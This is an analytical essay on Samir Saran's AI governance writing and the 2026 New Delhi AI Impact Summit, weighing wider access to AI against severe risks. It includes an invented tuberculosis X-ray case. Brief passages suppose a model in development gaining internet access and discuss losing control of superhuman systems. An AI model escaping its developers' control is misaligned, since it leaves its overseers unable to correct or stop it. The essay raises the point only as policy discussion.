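The AI Impact Summit was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in a developing country, and India could choose its subject. The summit declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has seven themes: access to AI resources, economic growth, security and trust, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. The access section comes first and is the closest to what Saran has argued for. In it, governments recognise that all countries need affordable AI resources to develop and use AI for their own citizens.

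The governments promised very little to bring this about. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short declaration. As the G20 had done with the One Future Alliance, the governments mostly "take note" of initiatives instead of funding or joining them. One of these initiatives is a charter on spreading access to AI, which 25 countries and organisations endorsed separately. Nolan points out that the declaration leaves out the hardest fact about access, which is that computing power, data and expertise are concentrated in a few countries and companies.

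The most practical of the initiatives is probably the Global AI Impact Commons, an online collection of AI projects that have already worked. Each entry lists the results, the partners, and the money and staff required. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, give the example of Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms. According to its entry, it needs modest resources and suits countries that share India's common law tradition. Courts in Africa are now trying it out. An official in another common law country could use the entry to work out whether her own courts could afford something similar. Singh and colleagues, whose institution helped build the collection, warn that it will need permanent staff and funding to stay reliable. They also think it should include projects that failed.

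### How many countries signed?

The number of endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration depends on the date. On 21 February Vaishnaw announced 88, from 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs now has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. A table by Singh and colleagues gives 92 countries plus two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

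Which countries signed matters more than how many did. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the statement at the previous summit, in Paris in 2025, signed this one, as did China and Russia. Getting those four governments to endorse the same text about AI is a real diplomatic success. Twelve African countries also signed, while GPAI has only one African member, though signing was free and GPAI charges a fee. South Africa, Argentina and Türkiye did not sign, although they belong to the G20. South Africa's absence is the most awkward for India, because the two countries had issued their joint statement on AI only fifteen months earlier.

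### What did the companies promise?

Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and India's Sarvam AI, signed a separate set of voluntary commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that governments can judge the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to test their models more thoroughly in under-represented languages and cultures. The second commitment could eventually lead the company behind the widow's voice assistant to check whether its model understands her dialect before a pension office relies on it.

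Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he calls the commitments a reasonable achievement and says that the organisers kept them "lightweight" and that two companies still declined to sign. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all. He hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments.

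The investment announcements were more impressive. Vaishnaw expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology in India within two years. Reliance, the biggest donor to Saran's foundation, pledged $110 billion over seven years with its telecoms arm, and the Adani Group pledged $100 billion by 2035. Both pledges extend beyond Vaishnaw's two-year period. On the sidelines of the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. If companies build even half of what they announced, the summit will have done more to expand India's computing capacity than to improve anyone else's access to computing.

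### Did India sideline safety?

Singh and colleagues counted the word "safety" fifteen times in the Bletchley declaration, fourteen times in the 2024 Seoul declaration and six times in the Paris statement. It does not appear in the New Delhi declaration. Ravindran's working group had "Safe and Trusted AI" in its name, but the matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025, so the change probably made the text easier for them to sign.

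Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, complained to Nolan that the official outcome left out risks that people had discussed urgently in the corridors, from child safety to loss of control over AI systems. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, see a wider move away from governance that began in Paris. They add that the organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the chief executives of the big technology companies attended, although the summit was the first in the series open to people without an invitation.

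Ravindran rejects the charge. According to the notes to his interview, which Carnegie India published, more than 60% of the summit's events were about "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration". In the AI-generated transcript, he gives the figure as an estimate and also lists access. Including access makes a big difference, because it was the summit's main theme and a session on cheaper computing power would count towards the 60%. Even a firm figure would not answer Brakel's complaint, which was about what governments and companies had agreed, not about the programme.

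Ravindran has a better argument, that it would have been wrong to open a summit in the Global South with a remote risk of human extinction when AI could improve basic health care and schooling for huge numbers of people. He also defines safety more broadly than the Bletchley organisers did, including the loss of jobs to systems that are not ready to work unsupervised. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* is similarly mild and finds that safety "still played a part" at an event more like a trade show than a policy conference.

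His working group produced two things. One is the Trusted AI Commons, a planned shared library of tests and benchmarks, especially for places with little money or data. Governments did not give it enough funding to develop new tests or benchmarks. The other is a guidance note on what a national AI policy should cover, which 22 countries endorsed. Ravindran says almost none of them would have endorsed a note that told them what to do. Both could help a health ministry choose a diagnostic tool, but they would do much less to restrain a company building a dangerous model.

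By June 2026, the risks the declaration left out were harder to treat as remote. Nidhi Singh, interviewing Ravindran, cited models that could find and exploit software flaws by themselves. He replied that people had not really expected this, and that India would have to rely on other countries' models to find the flaws in its own software.

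## How does Saran weigh AI's risks against access to it?

Saran's two most detailed pieces on AI are mostly about harm. In 2023 he and Manuel Muñiz called for treaties against dangerous uses of AI. In 2024 he and two ORF colleagues designed a system of regulation that allows a product to be shut down as a last resort. Other evidence could suggest that he puts access before safety, since he praises India's low-cost digital systems and his foundation spent months preparing for a summit whose declaration left out the word "safety". He has written much less about the risk that people might lose control of the most capable systems, which was a central concern at the Bletchley Park summit.

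### AGI and the treaties of 2023

Two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Muñiz and Saran wrote that AI could bring education and health care to millions of people whom existing systems neglect. They also warned that it could spread fake news, displace workers on a large scale and create tools "potentially inimical to our very existence". They then discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any cognitive task a human can.

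They report that "many believe" AGI will threaten humanity's existence, but don't say whether they agree. They do warn that a carelessly designed AGI could carry out its tasks in ways that "compromise fundamental elements of our humanity". The phrase is vague, but it sounds more like people losing their say over how they live than like extinction.

They want UN agreements to limit military uses of AI, starting with a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. They also want rules for cyberspace that cover attacks by autonomous bots, and trade rules that restrict exports that help governments suppress dissent. They propose a global Charter of Digital Rights because they fear "technological leviathans", meaning states and corporations that know everything about people and can steer or repress them.

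Muñiz and Saran use AGI, the largest danger, to show that the matter is urgent, but their proposals address nearer dangers. A weapons ban limits what armies do with AI, and a rights charter protects people from surveillance. None of these proposals would stop a company from building AGI. A treaty on AGI would need measures such as limits on training or inspections of laboratories, and they propose neither.

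The export rules could also limit access. The same software can help a city police force find a missing child or identify protesters, so a government that cannot buy it to identify protesters also cannot use it to find missing children. The essay does not settle who would decide which sales to allow.

### What would "Moving Horizons" have regulators do?

The 2024 report *Moving Horizons*, by Saran and colleagues, focuses on regulators rather than treaties and combines two established approaches. In responsive regulation, officials start with help and persuasion and turn to harsher measures only if a company does not cooperate. Its theorists draw this as a pyramid, with advice at the base and closure at the tip. In risk-based regulation, officials estimate the likelihood and severity of harm and concentrate on the riskiest products. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk in this way.

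The three authors doubt that classifying AI systems by risk is enough. Countries and industries tolerate different amounts of risk, and some risk remains even under strict controls. AI systems can also pick up new faults from their users after officials have classified them. The paper's title refers to this problem of regulating a moving target.

Their framework has four components. Regulators need the capacity to notice a new problem, work out which department should handle it and change their methods. They then map the risk, including its causes and severity, and decide who is liable for what. Companies would then have standards they can use to show they have reduced the risk, along with guidance on meeting them. Governments, businesses, users and academics would agree on these standards and keep revising them.

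The authors call the last component "networked escalation". A regulator can begin by letting a company regulate itself. If that fails, industry and professional bodies step in, then government agencies, and the final step is to shut the system down. The escalation is "networked" because a regulator in a developing country may be too weak to take on a multinational by itself. The authors also expect companies to cooperate more readily in the early steps if they believe the government can go as far as a shutdown.

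Saran and colleagues propose that AI products be released in three stages, an idea they take from Covid-19 vaccines. Developers would test a product first in a sandbox, a controlled setting where mistakes do little damage, then on a large population, and only then sell it. Governments insisted on testing vaccines even when delay meant more deaths, they argue, so AI companies can hardly claim that their products are too urgent to test.

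The comparison is a little generous to AI, because a developer can change a model overnight, whereas a vaccine stays the same after passing its trials. The authors partly address this by asking for regular audits, like a company's annual financial audit, with records that let an auditor trace what went wrong. They concede that existing methods for auditing algorithms badly need standardising.

They are also impatient with the many lists of ethical principles for AI that governments and companies have produced. They argue that these lists, because they are non-binding, let everyone bypass international law. Even the Council of Europe's AI treaty of May 2024, which is legally binding, disappoints them because it does not specify who is liable for harm. This position is tougher than that of the 2023 essay, which supported UNESCO's work on AI ethics. It is also awkward for India, whose February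 2026 declaration is entirely voluntary.

### An illustration: the hospital and the imported model

Saurabh Jain, an Indian government official, described AI that reads X-rays as a way to cope with the shortage of specialists in rural areas, according to Digital Watch's *MedTech and AI Innovations in Public Health Systems*. The following case is invented, but it illustrates this real need.

Suppose a hospital in Odisha, India, wants a tool that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis and writes a short report for the doctor. A start-up in Bengaluru makes one by adapting an American company's foundation model, and every X-ray goes to that company's servers. A missed case can kill the patient and infect the family, so a risk-based regulator would watch this tool much more closely than the hospital's appointment software.

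In the sandbox, the start-up runs the tool on 1,000 old X-rays from a large Delhi hospital, and it finds 92 of the 100 known tuberculosis cases. The start-up then tests the tool in twenty district hospitals, where doctors still read every X-ray themselves. There it finds only 71 of every 100 cases, because many of the X-ray machines are old and produce blurred images. The start-up retrains its part of the system on local images, the figure rises to 90, and the hospital in Odisha buys the tool. Without the population-scale test, nobody would have known about the blurred images until patients had gone home untreated.

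Six months later the American company updates its model. The tool starts to hallucinate, making confident claims with no basis in the image. It reports that a sick woman's lungs are clear, and the doctor, who has forty other patients waiting, sends her home.

Saran and his colleagues find problems with each legal option for assigning liability. Product liability depends on showing a defect, which is hard when the system's behaviour changes after sale. If the law treats the AI as an agent acting for whoever uses it, the hospital pays for a change it did not make and could not see. Making the AI itself a legal person raises the question of whether it can own property or sign contracts, and the woman could collect damages only if it had money. Saran and his colleagues do not choose among these options. Their framework only requires regulators to divide up responsibility. In this case, regulators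 would have to do so before the system is used on the first patient, for example by making the American company announce its updates and the start-up repeat its tests after each one.

Escalation works well up to a point. The start-up could voluntarily withdraw the tool and correct it. If it refused, an association of radiologists could advise its members to stop using the tool, and then the health authorities could suspend it. At the top of the pyramid, the government could ban it and perhaps block the American model in India.

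But that shuts down a product in one country without making the American company correct the model, withdraw it elsewhere or stop training the next one. The framework includes a shutdown but does not explain how an Indian regulator would impose one on a developer abroad. It mentions imported foundation models only briefly, as something the three-stage tests should examine for their effects on local people.

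The American company, however, could easily shut down the hospital's tool. Speaking about Indian companies that rent their AI from foreign clouds, the Indian foreign ministry official Amit Shukla told a conference in New Delhi, "One fine day, anybody can feel very upset about you and switch it off," according to ThePrint (2026).

The company could also halt its own training, which no Indian regulator could make it do. Suppose a model still in development got access to the internet, and the company paused the work until it had closed the gap. A framework that starts with testing on the way to market would not catch this problem, however well the Indian regulator did its job, because it would arise inside the laboratory before there was a product to sell.

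### Which risks are missing?

In *Moving Horizons*, Saran and colleagues discuss facial recognition that works badly on darker skin, hiring and credit software that discriminates, hallucinations, liability, and the concentration of data and computing power in a few companies. They also write about copyright, sex robots and military AI. They describe the arms market but do not repeat the 2023 call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

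They do not discuss AGI or loss of human control. They call AI systems "opaque, inscrutable, and autonomous", but they worry that this may leave a court unable to assign blame, whereas someone at Bletchley Park would have worried that nobody could stop the system. The omission is easy to defend in a report meant for regulators in countries that import AI, who deal with discrimination and wrong diagnoses far more often than with frontier laboratories. It is harder to reconcile with an essay one of the authors published thirteen months earlier, which treated AGI as a reason to act.

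India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, which put off a separate AI law, are softer than the framework. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". Like Saran and his co-authors, the government wants a company's responsibility to depend on its role and the level of risk. But the guidelines mostly stay at the bottom of the pyramid, with self-regulation and support. Saran and his co-authors think companies behave well at that level partly because they know that regulators can escalate to tougher measures. By their reasoning, the government has kept the cooperative part of responsive regulation but left out much of what makes it work.

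### "Abstract anxieties" about safety

The impression that Saran puts access ahead of safety probably comes partly from his colleagues. As the 2026 summit opened, Harsh Pant (2026), a vice president of ORF, wrote in *The AI Impact Summit 2026* that New Delhi wanted to move the conversation away from "abstract anxieties about safety and competitive advantage" and towards who benefits from AI, who is left out and who sets the rules. Pant was describing India's intention, but the word "abstract" is his, and he plainly approves of the change.

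Saran does give safety some weight. He lists "safe and trustworthy AI" among the summit's themes, and says that India needs coherent regulation at home if it wants to champion trustworthy AI abroad. Even so, the phrase would seem out of place in the 2023 essay. Muñiz and Saran present fears about AGI as something diplomats should deal with, while Pant presents them as a distraction that India has moved past.

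ORF's report on its 22 pre-summit events falls somewhere between the two. Yadav and colleagues write that safety and governance will remain important, but they find no universal "gold standards" for AI safety and prefer to check each use in its own setting. Participants in New Delhi wanted early-warning systems to detect risks before they spread. Speakers in Barcelona and Johannesburg warned against copying other countries' rules wholesale, and wanted regulation to be proportionate to actual harms and to what small firms can afford.

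This is sensible for the hospital, because a test in Odisha would reveal more about blurred X-rays than any certificate from Brussels. It suits foundation models less well, because thousands of products may use the same model, and a hidden flaw in it would affect all of them. Checking each use separately could miss the flaw each time. "Actual harms" is also a poor standard for a disaster that has not happened yet. *Moving Horizons* had put more weight on common standards and called the lack of universal ones a crucial challenge.

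### Has Saran's emphasis moved?

Saran's 2025 writing on AI focuses more on opportunity than his earlier work did. In his September foreword to Kuehn and Nandi's collection, he hoped that India and the United States would "define the advancement of humanity through technology". He mentions risk and safety once, in a list of the contributors' topics. In December, according to the Observer Research Foundation, he published a commentary titled *Beyond Chips, Data Centres Lies India's AI Opportunity*, though editors often write headlines.

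The shift may be smaller than it looks. A foreword written to thank twenty fellows would not normally propose a weapons treaty, and in the same year Saran and Sarma, in *GeoTechnoGraphy*, treated technology as both a threat to social cohesion and an opportunity for citizens. They worry there about who holds power over people, which was also the concern behind the "leviathans" of 2023. That concern has been the most consistent part of Saran's writing on risk over the three years, while AGI came up in 2023 and then largely dropped out.

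### Why put access first?

Access to AI is very uneven. High-income countries had 73% of the world's data centres in June 2025 and India had about 3%, according to World Bank data in Open's *Artificial Intelligence*. High-income countries also accounted for 58.4% of AI use in April 2025. Upper-middle-income countries accounted for 22.5% and lower-middle-income countries, including India, for 18.7%, which leaves less than half a percent for the poorest countries.

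Shrivastav (2026), in *New Delhi Architectures a 'Global South' Blueprint for Sovereign AI*, argues that the main danger for developing countries is missing the chance to use AI on chronic problems, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is a secondary danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise does not treat development as secondary to safety.

The argument gets stronger when one considers whom caution would harm. If Indian officials delayed the X-ray tool for a year because they worried about superintelligence, patients in Odisha would go undiagnosed. The delay would make no one safer, because the American company would still train its next model on schedule. A health ministry with a few AI specialists is surely right to have them check X-ray tools instead of writing papers on extinction.

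### Why put severe risks first?

The case for starting with severe risks is that some of them may be impossible to undo. A hospital that gets its AI tool three years late loses patients it could have saved, which is terrible, but it can still get the tool. People who lose control of a system more capable than they are may not get a second chance. People in Odisha would also suffer the consequences, without having had a say in whether to take the risk.

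The risk is also too near to leave for later. Reed (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Irving thinks the companies' plans for controlling such systems might work, but he sees no compelling evidence that the plans will still work once AI surpasses human level.

People outside the West share this worry. Shyam Saran, a former Indian foreign secretary who shares Samir Saran's surname, calls the prospect of an autonomous system with goals beyond human control a "threshold moment" for the species, according to *Implications of Artificial Intelligence on Geopolitics* in India's World. He sees great benefits for India in AI, but warns that the shift in focus from safety to opportunity should not hide the dangers. At the New Delhi summit, Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre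 on AI Governance, told Devex that she did not see "why the technology can't slow down" (*The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*, 2026).

### Where do the two aims collide?

Widening access to AI and limiting its risks usually don't conflict. A hospital needs a reliable tool built on an existing model, while the severe risks come mainly from the next, more powerful models. A government could subsidise the hospital's tool and support limits on the more powerful models. Pant's example of what India should promote is "small AI", cheap multilingual systems that work with poor internet connections, and a rule for the largest laboratories would hardly affect them.

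Risk and access conflict over copies of powerful models. The California discussion in which Saran took part led to a recommendation that countries in the Global South hold local copies of model weights. A copy on an Indian server would protect the hospital from the switch-off that Shukla fears. But if the model turned out to be good at breaking into hospital networks, its developer could not take the copy back. This hardly matters for a small X-ray model, but for the most capable models a guaranteed service would be safer than a copy, even though it would leave India more dependent.

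Saran's 2024 framework could support such a distinction, because it lets regulators choose a starting point on the pyramid based on the severity of the risk. A laboratory training a model that might escape control would not start with self-regulation. But the higher steps need an enforcer, which for a foreign laboratory means its own government or a treaty. Saran called for treaties in 2023, but on other subjects, and he has not yet connected treaties to his framework.

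Developing countries could press for it together. Participants in a session at the 2026 summit discussed how these countries might shape safety standards through collective action, according to *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, a blog post from NeGD, an Indian government agency. In his foreword to Strategic Foresight Group's *India's AI Gambit* (2026), the diplomat Pankaj Saran (not Samir Saran) says the paper makes a strong case for Indian leadership in governing AI. He also calls for a broad public conversation that includes scientists, members of parliament and young people. India's obvious leverage over the companies is its huge number of users. To use that leverage, India would have to be willing to keep a company's models out of the country, and the hospital in Odisha might then lose its X-ray tool.
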